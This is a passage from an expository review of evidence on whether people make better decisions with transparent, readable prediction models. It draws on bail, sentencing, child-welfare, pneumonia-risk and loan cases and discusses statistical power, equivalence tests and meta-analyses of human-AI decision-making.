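Only the right-hand column contains overrides, since the judge can't override a recommendation without seeing it. With the printout, the judge departed from about a quarter of all recommendations and almost half of those for cash bail. The left-hand column gives a baseline, showing that the judge would have agreed with about 70% of the recommendations without seeing them. Seeing them raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0).

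The judge imposed cash bail more often when the recommendation was cash bail and less often when it was a signature bond. These changes almost cancelled out, so the overall use of cash bail stayed about the same. Imai and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that the score made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high scores, which an overall average would not show.

### Whether the decisions got better

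Ben-Michael and colleagues count it as a mistake when a judge gives a signature bond to someone who then misses court, or demands cash from someone who would have come back without paying. Nobody can observe the second kind of mistake directly, because the judge's demand for cash makes it impossible to see what the person would have done on a signature bond.

Random assignment gets around this problem. Let D = 0 stand for a signature bond and D = 1 for cash bail, and let Y be 1 if the person would miss court on a signature bond and 0 if not. The rate of mistakes is

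P(Y = 1, D = 0) + P(Y = 0, D = 1).

The second term equals P(Y = 0) − P(Y = 0, D = 0). Because the case number determined who got a printout, P(Y = 0) should be the same in both groups, so it cancels when one group's rate is subtracted from the other's. The difference then depends only on people with signature bonds, whose behaviour the court can record.

In the 943 cases without the printout, 218 people with signature bonds missed court and 487 did not. In the 948 cases with it, 221 missed court and 484 did not. The difference as a share of cases was (218 − 487) / 943 = −28.5% without the printout and (221 − 484) / 948 = −27.7% with it, so the rate of mistakes was about 0.8 percentage points higher with the printout. By the same calculation, the rate with the printout was 1.7 points lower for new crimes and 2.0 points higher for new violent crimes.

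These changes are well within the 95% margins of error, which are about 5 to 7 points either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement after taking other characteristics of the cases into account. The trial is good evidence against a large benefit, but it could easily have missed a change of 2 or 3 points in either direction.

Always following the score would probably have led to worse decisions. The trial had no group of cases that the score decided alone, but the researchers could calculate limits on how it would have performed. For missed court dates and violent crime, the score alone would have made significantly more mistakes than the judge did, with or without the printout. In particular, it tended to recommend cash bail too often for people who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond.

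A judge who rejects almost half the cash-bail recommendations may therefore be using a flawed tool sensibly. At Tapestry, by contrast, overruling the model was associated with worse results. A high override rate alone doesn't show which of these is happening.

The fault in Dane County may also lie outside the published weights. Imai and colleagues suggest that the recommendations may be too severe unless the county considers a new crime or a missed court date sufficiently serious. That judgement of seriousness enters partly through the rule that converts scores into recommendations, so a judge could know the weight of every factor and still not see why the recommendation was so strict.

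### What a trial with and without a score leaves out

The judge saw either the complete printout or nothing. The trial had no group in which the judge saw only the recommendation, without the weights and supporting facts, so it measures the effect of having a score but can't isolate the effect of seeing what the score was based on. Transparency may have helped the judge reject harsh recommendations, or it may have made no difference. The judge may not have read the published weights, and the printout listed the facts behind the score but not the arithmetic.

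The comparison may also understate the effect of showing judges the score. The trial randomised cases, so a judge could see the printout in one hearing and not in the next. After a few months, the judge may have learned which facts raise the score and considered them in every hearing, much as people in the apartment-price pilot study learned the formula's weights. Decisions in the two groups of cases would then become more alike, especially if the score is easy to learn.

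The 1,891 cases come from the first year of a two-and-a-half-year trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues treat their results as an illustration of their method. Griffin, Danser and colleagues reported on the whole trial in January 2024, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Clark-Bernhardt's memo of December 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, had announced that county staff would print the score for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. This was four years before that report, and before the two-year follow-up of the trial's defendants could be complete.

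### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gives judges a points score when they sentence people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied what happened when the state adopted it. Judges changed their sentences in response, but the researchers detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter sentences to people with lower scores, so judges did pay attention to the score. They found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time, a decline that an hour-long experiment can't detect.

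Judges departed from the recommendations in systematic ways, which Stevenson and Doleac take as a sign that they had aims besides preventing crime. For example, a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is more likely to reoffend than a 45-year-old and still give him a shorter sentence because he is less mature and has his life ahead of him. Her sentence would count as an override in any statistics, but she understood the score and found no error in it, so the override doesn't show whether she can tell when a prediction is wrong.

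A readable score could encourage departures like this. A judge who sees that a defendant's youth added points can decide to disregard them, whereas with a hidden score she would have to guess how much youth counted. Whether disregarding those points is an improvement depends on the purpose of the sentence, and a study that measures only crime and incarceration would miss any such benefit.

Like the trial in Dane County, the study compares having a score with not having one, so it can't separate the effect of readable weights from the effect of receiving a recommendation. It also follows a policy change instead of assigning scores at random, so researchers have to account statistically for other changes around the same time that could have affected sentences.

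### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

People sometimes resist bad predictions without seeing how the model works. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found this in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), a study of the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline staff take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether the county should investigate. A model gives them a risk score from 1 to 20 based on the county's records about the family.

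A technical fault caused the system to calculate some of the model's inputs wrongly, so staff saw some incorrect scores. The researchers could compare the displayed scores with corrected ones. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. However, some wrong scores still influenced decisions.

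The staff didn't see the model's weights or calculations, but they had heard the caller's account of what was happening to the child, which the model didn't use. They could also look up the family's history in the county's records. If the fault led the model to miss several earlier reports about a family, a worker who had just read those reports would have good reason to find the low score odd.

A worker who overrides a wrong score may not have noticed anything odd about it. Suppose she always forms her own view from the call and the records, then moves halfway towards the displayed score. If her own view and the correct score are both 16, a correct display leaves her at 16. If the system shows 6 by mistake, she ends up at 11, five points away from the display. She has departed further from the wrong score than from the right one, although she treated both the same way. The overrides may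 therefore reflect independent judgement more than an ability to recognise particular errors.

The fault allowed a comparison that researchers could not ethically have set up, because they would have had to deliberately show false scores for children at risk. The study shows that people can resist some errors without seeing a model's formula. Because there was no group of staff who could read the model, it doesn't show whether seeing the formula would have helped them resist more.

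To catch this fault, staff would have needed to see the values that the system had fed into the model. Showing them the weights would probably have helped little, because the weights were not the problem. A line such as "earlier reports: 0" next to the score would have revealed the mistake to anyone with the family's file open. The printout in Dane County included supporting facts of this kind, so a judge or a defence lawyer could check them against the court record.

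## Cases in which people inspected and corrected the model itself

A bail judge or a hotline worker has little time to decide whether a prediction is wrong for one person. The people who build or approve a model can spend days reading it, looking for rules that would give bad predictions for a whole group. Any correction or mistake they make affects every later case. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues read their model this way when they used the weight it gave to bathrooms to design apartments that it would misprice.

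Most of the evidence on inspecting the model itself comes from case reports, in which a team describes faults it found in its own model.

### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case, which began in the mid-1990s. Researchers on a large project wanted to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86 at ranking patients by risk, where 1 is perfect, while logistic regression scored 0.77.

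The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules. According to one of these rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This contradicts medical knowledge, but it matched the data, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Following a model that recommended sending asthmatics home would have deprived them of the treatment that lowered their risk.

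The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as retraining the networks without asthmatics, but they were more worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so appeared to be at low risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression, although it was less accurate. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could fix that by changing one weight.

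Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. The model had 56 charts and ranked patients slightly better than logistic regression (0.857 against 0.843). One chart again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma.

An editor can delete such a chart or redraw it. The model adds the contributions of all charts to a baseline of about −2.2 and converts the total to a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). Suppose asthma contributes −0.3, a made-up figure, and a patient with asthma is otherwise average. His total is −2.5, so his predicted risk of death is 7.6%. Deleting the chart returns his total to −2.2 and his predicted risk to 10%. If a doctor redraws the chart so that asthma adds 0.3, the patient's predicted risk rises to 13%. The doctor can't use the data to check whether 0.3 is the right amount, because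 they don't show what happens to asthmatics who go home.

### How much of the story is documented

The asthma chart is well documented, but other parts of the story rest on inference. Caruana and colleagues inferred that the neural networks had "certainly" learned the pattern because the rule program had, but they don't show any network's predictions for asthmatics. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) said only that the network "probably" had learned it. The explanation for asthmatics' lower death rate has also varied. The 2015 paper states as fact that intensive care lowered the rate, but gives no figures on who received it. A 2022 paper that Caruana co-wrote says researchers "suspect" that asthmatics received care earlier.

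A related finding makes the inference about the networks more plausible. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) describes an additive model of the same pneumonia data whose predicted risk drops sharply after the age of 100. The paper reports the same drop in two black-box models, where it is harder to detect.

Caruana and colleagues also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. They suspect that, as with asthma, these patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The original project's researchers had readable models and were worried about this kind of pattern, yet they recognised only the asthma problem, possibly because it was the easiest to spot.

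Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on the model's purpose. Caruana, in his slides for *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), calls the original model correct for insurers, who want to predict deaths under the usual care. The model needs repair only if a hospital wants to use it to decide who gets that care. Someone who knows the medicine but not the model's purpose could therefore make the wrong correction.

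### Editing a curve by hand

Changing a model's weights used to require programming. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, which lets people edit an additive model with a mouse. Users open the chart for one feature and select part of its curve. They can drag that part up or down, replace it with a straight line, set it level with a neighbouring part, or delete its effect. Another button makes the curve rise or fall steadily while changing it as little as possible.

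After each edit, the tool recalculates the model's accuracy for all patients, for those affected by the edit, or for a subgroup such as women. It records every edit with a note of the reason, and the user can undo any of them.

Two physicians on the research team used the tool with their colleagues on video calls. One edited a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, which the team had fitted to records of 26,564 children. The other discussed the pneumonia model while a machine-learning researcher made the changes. These are some of their edits:

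| Model and feature | What the curve showed | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, temperature | A peak in risk at 96°F | Straight line from 95 to 96.5°F |
| Sepsis, temperature | A dip in risk between 103 and 104°F | Flattened |
| Sepsis, blood pressure | Risk falling again at the lowest readings | Held at the higher level |
| Pneumonia, age | A sudden rise between 86 and 87 | Straight line from 81 to 87 |
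| Pneumonia, age | A sharp drop after 100 | Set level with slightly younger patients |
| Pneumonia, asthma | Lower risk | Effect deleted |

The physician also used medical knowledge to decide what to leave alone. In the sepsis model, predicted risk stayed fairly flat when a child took between 8 and 28 more breaths a minute than normal. Children with asthma or bronchiolitis often breathe that fast without needing treatment for sepsis, so instead of smoothing the curve into a straight line, the physician chose the smallest change that stopped the predicted risk from falling as breathing got faster.

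Some edits depended on values as well as knowledge. The lowest blood-pressure readings were probably measurement errors, but the physician still wanted the model to treat them as high risk, because missing a case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm. Wang and colleagues would make different edits to a model for prostate cancer screening, where they consider false alarms more harmful than missed cases.

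### Whether the edited models were better

The edit for patients over 100 affected 28 people in a sample of 5,000. It caused the model to misclassify two more survivors as deaths, so accuracy fell by 0.0004.

This small loss in accuracy doesn't show that the edit was wrong. If very old patients survived because they received extra care, a model that ignores their good survival rate will fit the old records worse but may be safer for deciding who gets care. But if they survived because they were unusually robust, the edit removed a real effect. Accuracy on the old records falls in both cases, so the editor can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

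Caruana and colleagues had considered that the rise in predicted risk at 86 might occur because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or because the model produced it by accident. The straight line raises the predicted risk for people from 81 to 86, but an editor could also have smoothed the curve by lowering the risk for those over 86. The team chose the edit that makes hospitals less likely to send someone home wrongly. That choice was sensible, but it was based on caution rather than evidence about the true risk.

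Another problem is that the sepsis model predicts whether a child received treatment for sepsis, not whether the child had it. A highly accurate model would therefore reproduce doctors' past decisions, including their mistakes.

Wang and colleagues accept that an edited model should be judged by how it performs in use. They planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and follow the results. Their paper shows that physicians can bring a model into line with their clinical judgement, but it reports no patient outcomes, so it does not show whether patients do better.

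### Seven data scientists and a loan model

Wang and colleagues also tested the tool with seven data scientists, whom they recruited through the website of a software library for additive models. All seven had built such models at work. After an eight-minute tutorial, they edited a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay a loan. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the tool 6.1 for ease of use and 7 for enjoyment.

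The study provides little evidence on whether people can find faults, because the researchers gave participants a list of suggested edits. One suggestion was to smooth a sudden drop in the score for loans between $2,000 and $4,000. Participants could also look for surprising patterns on their own, but the researchers did not count how many they found or missed.

The data scientists mostly agreed on the facts about one part of the model but differed on whether to change it. Among borrowers with very little debt, the model predicted a lower chance of repayment for those with less debt. Five participants thought this made sense, since such people may have little experience with loans. Two of the five raised the score anyway, one because they thought a lender shouldn't punish people for having no debt. A third kept the curve's trend, and a fourth would not have changed it without asking finance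 experts.

Two participants also had a legal reason to edit models at work. Lenders must explain rejections to applicants, and an odd curve is hard to justify over the phone. Such edits can make a model easier to defend without making it more accurate. One participant said that removing small bumps and enforcing steady trends had improved the accuracy of models in use, but the paper gives no figures.

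### When the fault is spread over several features

Training fits all of an additive model's curves together, so a curve can depend on which other features the model includes. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a feature and retraining would change some of the remaining curves.

If a hospital removes the asthma variable from the data and retrains the pneumonia model, part of the reduction in predicted risk that was linked to asthma may shift to wheezing, because many asthmatic patients wheeze and they still survived unusually often. Someone who checks only that the asthma chart is gone would think the problem was solved. Deleting the chart without retraining prevents this shift, but the charts for wheezing and chronic lung disease may already contain part of the same effect.

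The opposite mistake is to correct a weight that only looks wrong. For example, the eight-feature apartment model has a negative weight for rooms, and an editor who set it to zero would make the model overprice large apartments.

GAM Changer helps with part of this problem. When a user selects part of a curve, the tool lists the features on which the affected people differ most from everyone else. For patients over 100, the list showed that the edit mainly affected women. But the tool doesn't recalculate the other curves to show whether they contain the same fault.

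### Wrong answers in the right formula

Even a sound model gives a bad prediction if someone enters the wrong facts. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) describes how this happened to Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York. He was denied parole in 2016, partly because COMPAS rated him a high risk for misconduct in prison. He had not broken a prison rule in ten years, but the evaluator had ticked "yes" for question 19, which asked whether he appeared to have "notable disciplinary issues".

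Rodríguez could see the answer but not its weight, so he couldn't tell from his own form whether the error mattered. He compared his results with those of other prisoners. One had the same answers except for question 19. Another had that one answer changed from "yes" to "no", and his score dropped from 8 to 1. In effect, Rodríguez did counterfactual simulation using other people's forms instead of the model. With a published formula, he could have calculated the effect himself, and so could a prisoner with no one to compare with.

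Seeing the formula would not have got the entry corrected, though. A staff member agreed in writing that the answer should change, but according to Washington Monthly, nobody ever fixed the score. The board granted him parole after a hearing in January 2017, with the high score still on file. Question 19 also asks for an opinion, so he and the evaluator could have disagreed about what counts as "notable" even if both had seen the whole calculation.

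In San Francisco, the court used the Public Safety Assessment, the same published points score that judges in Dane County received, which is based on a form with only nine questions. ABC7 News reports that a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer saw the scores of a 19-year-old whose form wrongly stated that he had never served a sentence. The judge released him, and police accused him of taking part in a murder five days after his release. TRAILS's *When Government Rules by Software, Citizens Are Left in the Dark* cites the district attorney's office as saying that the tool would have recommended holding him if staff had entered his earlier jail term. As at the child-welfare hotline, people could catch the error only by comparing the inputs with the records.

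Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) argue in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* that errors should still be easier to find among nine answers than among the 137 that COMPAS uses. They identified people in Florida with long criminal records and low COMPAS scores, but couldn't tell whether the scores were wrong, partly because the formula was secret. They also had none of the answers to the 12 questions about work and education or the 10 about drug use, so they couldn't have recalculated the scores even if the weights had been published.

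Knowing part of a formula can reveal a wrong input. Rudin and colleagues used the lowest COMPAS scores at each age to estimate how the score depends on age. A few people scored lower than seemed possible for their age, so the researchers concluded that their recorded ages were probably wrong. The estimate is a conjecture, but anyone could make the same check reliably if the actual relationship between age and score were published.

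### Looking for faults on purpose

Case reports can't show how often readers find faults, because the total number of faults is unknown. A better test would be to plant faults in a model and see who finds them. Kaur and colleagues ran a similar test with faults planted in the data, but their counts combine results for the transparent model and the black box.

A stronger study would randomly give some experts the transparent model and others an equally accurate black box with a tool for changing one feature and seeing how the prediction changes. The second group might do quite well, because anyone who thinks to raise a patient's age from 95 to 105 can find the drop in predicted risk after 100. A readable curve has the advantage of showing the drop even to people who hadn't thought to check for it.

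The test should also count sound charts that experts change by mistake. Suppose 4 of the 56 pneumonia charts are harmful, and a doctor corrects 3 of them but also alters a tenth of the other 52. She would change about five sound charts, more than the three harmful ones she fixed. The risk is realistic, because Hegselmann's doctors could not agree on which charts to keep. Reviewers of a very large model may not read most of its charts. Caruana and colleagues' second model, which predicts hospital readmission, had more than 4,000 terms, and they discussed only the six most important for each of three patients.

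*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) proposes two criteria that would help here, although it is about deep neural networks. The first is how precisely a study describes the action that follows from an explanation, and the second is how well the study has tested whether that action is useful. The edits made with GAM Changer do very well on the first criterion, since the GAM Changer paper gives the exact range of each change. They do poorly on the second until someone measures what happens to patients.

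The published cases are also not fully independent. Caruana co-wrote both the pneumonia paper and the work on GAM Changer, and both use the same pneumonia data. Researchers who promote readable models have good reason to publish a fault they found by reading one. A team that reads all its charts and finds nothing has much less to report, and may never learn of any fault it missed.

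## What null results in user studies can and cannot show

User studies can understate how useful it is to read a model, just as case reports can overstate it. Many user studies report "no significant difference" between people who saw an explanation and people who didn't, and readers can easily mistake this for proof that explanations make no difference.

### Pooling the experiments

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one average. The experiments measure different things, so researchers first convert each difference between two groups into standard deviations, a measure called g. If people's test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and an AI raises the average by 5 points, g is 0.5.

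*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 such differences, which came from 106 experiments according to MIT Sloan. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for newer experiments and extract the results. It pooled 1,955 differences from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
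|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | g = 0.64 | g = 0.53 |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | g = −0.23 | g = −0.35 |
| Explanations | No significant improvement in decisions | Larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002) |

People therefore benefit from AI on average, but the person or the AI alone, whichever is stronger, would often do better still. The 2024 finding on explanations comes from a summary by Guo and colleagues, who add that roughly half of the studies provided explanations.

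The 2026 result in favor of explanations comes from comparing experiments in which the AI gave explanations with other experiments in which it didn't. The AIs that gave explanations may also have been more accurate, or had easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and did not correct for multiple comparisons. The gains are also relative to people who had no AI, so they include the benefit of the AI's answers.

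*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) made a more useful comparison. It found that people did better with an explained AI than without AI, but it found no effect from adding explanations to the AI's predictions. The paper described itself as an initial synthesis, and the field has grown a lot since.

These averages are weak evidence about transparent models. The 2026 analysis covers generative AI, such as chatbots, and excludes simple predictive models and rule-based decision aids, which rules out points scores. The earlier analyses cover AI assistance in general, where post-hoc explanations are far more common than readable formulas. Only a few teams have shown people the same advice with and without a readable calculation, as in the apartment-price and sales-forecasting experiments.

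Results also vary widely around the averages. In the 2026 analysis, about 93% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance. Raees and Papangelis's review of appropriate reliance lists seven studies in which the researchers' intervention had a positive effect, five in which it had a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. An average near zero could come from many explanations that do nothing, or from some that help and others that do harm.

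### Why "not significant" does not mean "no effect"

Suppose an experiment finds a small difference between two groups. If the researchers repeated it with new participants, the difference would vary by chance, and the standard error measures how much it typically varies. Researchers usually call a difference significant if it is at least 1.96 times its standard error.

Power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant difference if there is a real one of a given size. If the real difference is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, the measured difference will fall below that threshold about half the time, so the power is only about 50%. At the usual target of 80% power, which requires a real difference of about 2.8 standard errors, one experiment in five will still miss it.

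If each participant contributes one average score, and d is the real difference in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is about

n = 2 × (2.8 / d)².

Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation requires 63 people per group, but detecting a difference of 0.1 requires almost 1,600. In the speed-dating experiments, explanations raised weight of advice by roughly 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations. An experiment with 50 people per group, like the one by Alufaisan and colleagues on income and reoffending, would detect an effect of that size only about one time in ten. If such an experiment finds no effect, it rules out a large one but provides almost no evidence about whether there is a small one.

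### What the apartment-price experiment rules out

The first apartment-price experiment was much larger, with about 250 people per group. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used estimates from a small pilot to choose this size, aiming for 80% power to detect a $50,000 difference in deviation, the distance between a person's estimate and the model's prediction. This means they expected a standard error of about $18,000 ($50,000 / 2.8).

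The data turned out to be more precise than the plan assumed, so the experiment could detect some benefits below $50,000. Average deviation was $155,000 for people who saw the two-feature formula and $151,000 for people with the hidden eight-feature model. The test statistic, which is the difference divided by its standard error, was 0.67, so the standard error was about $4,000 / 0.67, or $6,000.

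This could be off by $1,500 either way because the published averages are rounded to the nearest $1,000. A table in the paper's appendix allows a second estimate. Across both versions of the model, showing people the weights changed deviation by about $12,000, with an F statistic of 5.83. F is the square of the ratio of the difference to its standard error, so this standard error was $12,000 / √5.83, or about $5,000. That comparison uses all four groups. With only two, the standard error is √2 times as large, or about $7,000.

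Taking the larger value to be safe, the 95% interval is

$4,000 ± 1.96 × $7,000, or about −$10,000 to $18,000.

Negative values mean that people followed the visible formula more closely. The experiment is good evidence that seeing the formula brought people at most about $10,000 closer to the model's predictions. Copying every prediction would have removed the $151,000 deviation and reduced people's average error from $234,000 to about $165,000. If smaller moves help in proportion, moving $10,000 closer would reduce the error by about $5,000, or 2%.

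The same method works for accuracy. People with the two-feature model were wrong by $233,000 on average when they saw the weights and by $232,000 when they didn't. The standard error is again about $7,000, so the data are hard to reconcile with seeing the weights reducing the error by more than about $13,000. People who didn't see the weights could have reduced their error by $67,000 by copying the model's predictions, so seeing the weights delivered at most about a fifth of that improvement.

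These intervals are narrow enough to be informative, but they account only for chance differences between participants. Everyone priced the same apartments, and the results could differ with other apartments or another formula. The intervals are also rough because they are calculated from rounded averages. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have published their data and code, so anyone could calculate exact ones.

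### Testing for equivalence

Researchers who want to show that transparency makes no important difference can run an equivalence test. They first choose the smallest difference that would matter, called the margin, then test whether the data rule out both a benefit and a harm of at least that size. At the usual 5% level, the data do so if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

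In the apartment-price experiment, the 90% interval for the difference in deviation between the two displays runs from about −$7,500 to $15,500. The displays count as equivalent with a margin of $20,000 but not with one of $10,000, because people who see the formula could still stay $15,000 further from the model. The interval does rule out a $10,000 benefit from showing the formula.

The conclusion depends on the margin, so researchers should choose it before they see the data, and they should consider the expense and other drawbacks of transparency. A clinic can print the weights of its score on the appointment screen for almost nothing, so even a 1% improvement might be worth having. If the clinic would have to replace an accurate black box or train its staff, it should require a larger improvement.

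### Other reasons for finding nothing

Even a very large experiment can find no benefit for reasons that have little to do with transparency, and each reason suggests something to check.

| Possible reason | Check | First apartment-price experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No room for improvement | Compare people's scores without the formula with the best possible score | Plenty of room: copying the predictions would have cut errors by more than a quarter |
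| Participants don't know the subject | Test their knowledge and compare those who have it with those who don't | Lay people, no test |
| Too few model errors | Calculate power separately for cases the model gets badly wrong | Two unusual apartments out of twelve |
| Weak incentives | Randomly offer some participants a bonus for accuracy | Everyone received $2.50 |
| Short exposure | Look for a growing gap between early and late cases | Ten practice apartments with feedback, twelve without |
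| Poor display | Test whether people can predict the model's output | Good with two weights, worse than no weights with eight |
| Wrong outcome | State in advance what transparency should change, and measure that | Measured simulation, deviation and correction of errors |

Researchers can check whether a task leaves room for improvement before they recruit any participants. Guo and colleagues give an example with hospital records and chest X-rays, in which a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. In their payoff scheme, an ideal reasoner who uses all the information scores about 0.12 more than one who makes the same choice for every patient. That is an improvement of roughly 25%, so the task is worth studying. If it had been 1%, no explanation could have helped much, and a null result would have been almost certain.

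It is hard to show each participant enough model errors. If a model is right 90% of the time, a participant who judges 20 cases sees only about two errors. The researcher could raise this to ten, but then the model would be right only half the time and participants would soon learn to distrust it. It is better to keep the model's usual accuracy and recruit more participants.

A bonus may lead people to read the formula more carefully or to try to beat a good model. If everyone in a study is offered the same bonus, the researcher can't separate these effects from the effect of the formula, so the study needs a comparison group that isn't offered that bonus.

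A null result may sometimes be due to the particular model tested. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may have found bathrooms and square feet a less natural pair of features than, say, bedrooms and bathrooms. Participants could also see six features that the two-feature model ignored, so they may have thought it too simple. The researchers wonder whether people would have judged the model differently if they had known that adding these features would not improve it. An experiment could test this by telling only half of the participants.

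The last row of the table matters most for the practical uses of transparency. A prisoner who wants to know whether a wrong answer changed his score needs to recalculate it, and a developer needs to find bad rules. An experiment in which people price apartments one at a time can't show that formulas are useless for either purpose.

However, anyone who dislikes a null result can find at least one of these reasons afterwards. They can object that lay participants should have been experts, or that expert participants should have had more time. The checks are most convincing when researchers plan them in advance and say which result would change their minds. A study that passes all seven and still finds a narrow interval around zero is strong evidence against a benefit in that setting.

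### Easier tasks and people's preferences

Good experiments on decisions are expensive, so many researchers use a proxy, an easier measure that they hope will predict the results of such an experiment. They may ask people to predict the model's output or to say which explanation they prefer.

The meal experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) directly tested this shortcut, although their explanations came from a simulated AI rather than a transparent model. Both proxies, the easier task and people's preferences, would have misled a designer. Results from the easier task wrongly predicted which explanations people preferred when they judged the food themselves, and those people caught fewer errors with the explanations they preferred.

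The first apartment-price experiment shows the same problem with a transparent model. Seeing the two-feature model's weights helped people guess its output but didn't make their own estimates more accurate. A study that measured only the guesses would have reported a clear success for the visible weights.

Stated confidence was also a poor guide to how closely people followed a model. It was 0.23 standard deviations higher for the visible two-feature model than for the hidden eight-feature one, but people followed the two about equally closely.

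A null result on a proxy task can mislead too. Someone may be unable to predict a score's output from memory and still notice that the score leaves out an important fact. If a clinic tested its staff only on predicting from memory, it might discard a display that helps them at the front desk.

### Language models as stand-ins for participants

*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to compare explanations on a realistic task. Researchers give a language model the same task, data and explanations that a person would receive, and record its answers over many runs. They then rank the explanations by the language model's average performance or rating. The ranking is supposed to match the one human participants would produce, even if the scores differ.

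The researchers compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers. If both read a few degrees too high, they can still show which of two rooms is warmer. In their notation, let μ be the human average for an explanation and ε the error in the language model's average. The language model is sure to rank explanations i and j correctly if

|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|.

The method is most reliable when people do much better with one explanation than with the other. When the real difference is close to zero, even a small error can reverse the ranking of the two explanations. But these are the cases where experiments with people tend to produce null results and researchers most need help.

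Kenny and colleagues tested 14 language models on adaptations of five human studies. The average rank correlation with the human results was 0.65, where 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relationship. This average is less impressive than it sounds, because three of the five studies ranked only three conditions, and a random ranking of three conditions without ties scores 0.5 or more half the time. The results also varied between models. When the task was to improve a classifier by changing its training data, five of the 14 models had correlations with intervals entirely above zero, and two had correlations of −0.5.

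In the most relevant of the five studies, people predicted income from census data. They did best when the AI's advice came with examples of similar cases, and worse with highlighted features than with no AI. Agreement with this ranking was positive for all 14 language models, but the interval was entirely above zero for only eight. Because the study's control group had no AI advice, even perfect agreement wouldn't show that language models can predict what an explanation adds to the AI's advice. A similar task with short biographies left little room for improvement because the language models did so well unaided.

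Collecting more responses from a language model, even 10,000, gives a more precise estimate of what it does but can't correct any systematic difference between its responses and people's. With 100 responses per model, Kenny and colleagues recovered about 93% of the pairwise rankings, but these were the language model's own rankings from the full data.

There is a further reason for doubt when the model being studied is transparent. One explanation for the harm in the apartment-price experiments is that people overlooked the three bathrooms on a crowded screen. A language model that receives "bathrooms: 3" as text may not overlook it in the same way. None of the five studies compared a transparent model with the same model when its workings were hidden, but repeating the apartment-price experiments with language models would be a good test. If they didn't reproduce the harm, researchers would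 have a reason not to use them for this purpose.

Kenny and colleagues expect the method to complement user testing, not replace it. It could help a team choose which three of twenty displays to test on people. A null result from a language model shouldn't count as evidence that people gain nothing.

### Positive and harmful results need the same checks

Small experiments can exaggerate effects as well as miss them. Suppose a formula has a real benefit equal to one standard error. An experiment will find a significant difference only about 17% of the time, and when it does, the measured benefit will be at least 1.96 standard errors, almost twice the real one. If journals publish only significant results, every published estimate will be far too large. For this reason, the gain of 14.7 percentage points among three intensive-care clinicians deserves extra caution.

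The pooled data in the 2026 analysis show a sign of this problem, since smaller experiments reported larger benefits from working with AI than larger ones did (p < 0.001). A standard method for estimating how many studies are missing found none, but Vaccaro and colleagues say this isn't conclusive. They included only peer-reviewed papers, so they would have missed any unpublished null results.

Testing many outcomes creates a similar bias. If a formula has no effect and a team runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one significant result is 64%. Pre-registration guards against this. It matters as much for findings of surprising harm as for findings of benefit, because a paper that contradicts a popular belief also attracts attention.

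The evidence of harm in the apartment-price experiments is fairly strong, since the harm recurred after the team had predicted it, but its size is uncertain. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights stayed about $37,000 closer to the bad prediction for the three-bathroom apartment (95% interval roughly $12,000 to $61,000), according to the variance tables in the paper's appendix.

In the third experiment, where people priced every apartment before they saw the model, the difference was about $3,000 and not significant. This doesn't show that pricing the apartments first removed the harm, because the interval runs from about −$24,000 to $29,000 and so includes a harm almost as large as the first estimate. The estimates from the two experiments differ by $34,000, with a standard error of about $18,000, which is not quite significant (p = 0.06). The change in procedure may have helped,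 but the evidence for that is weaker than it seems when one result is significant and the other is null.

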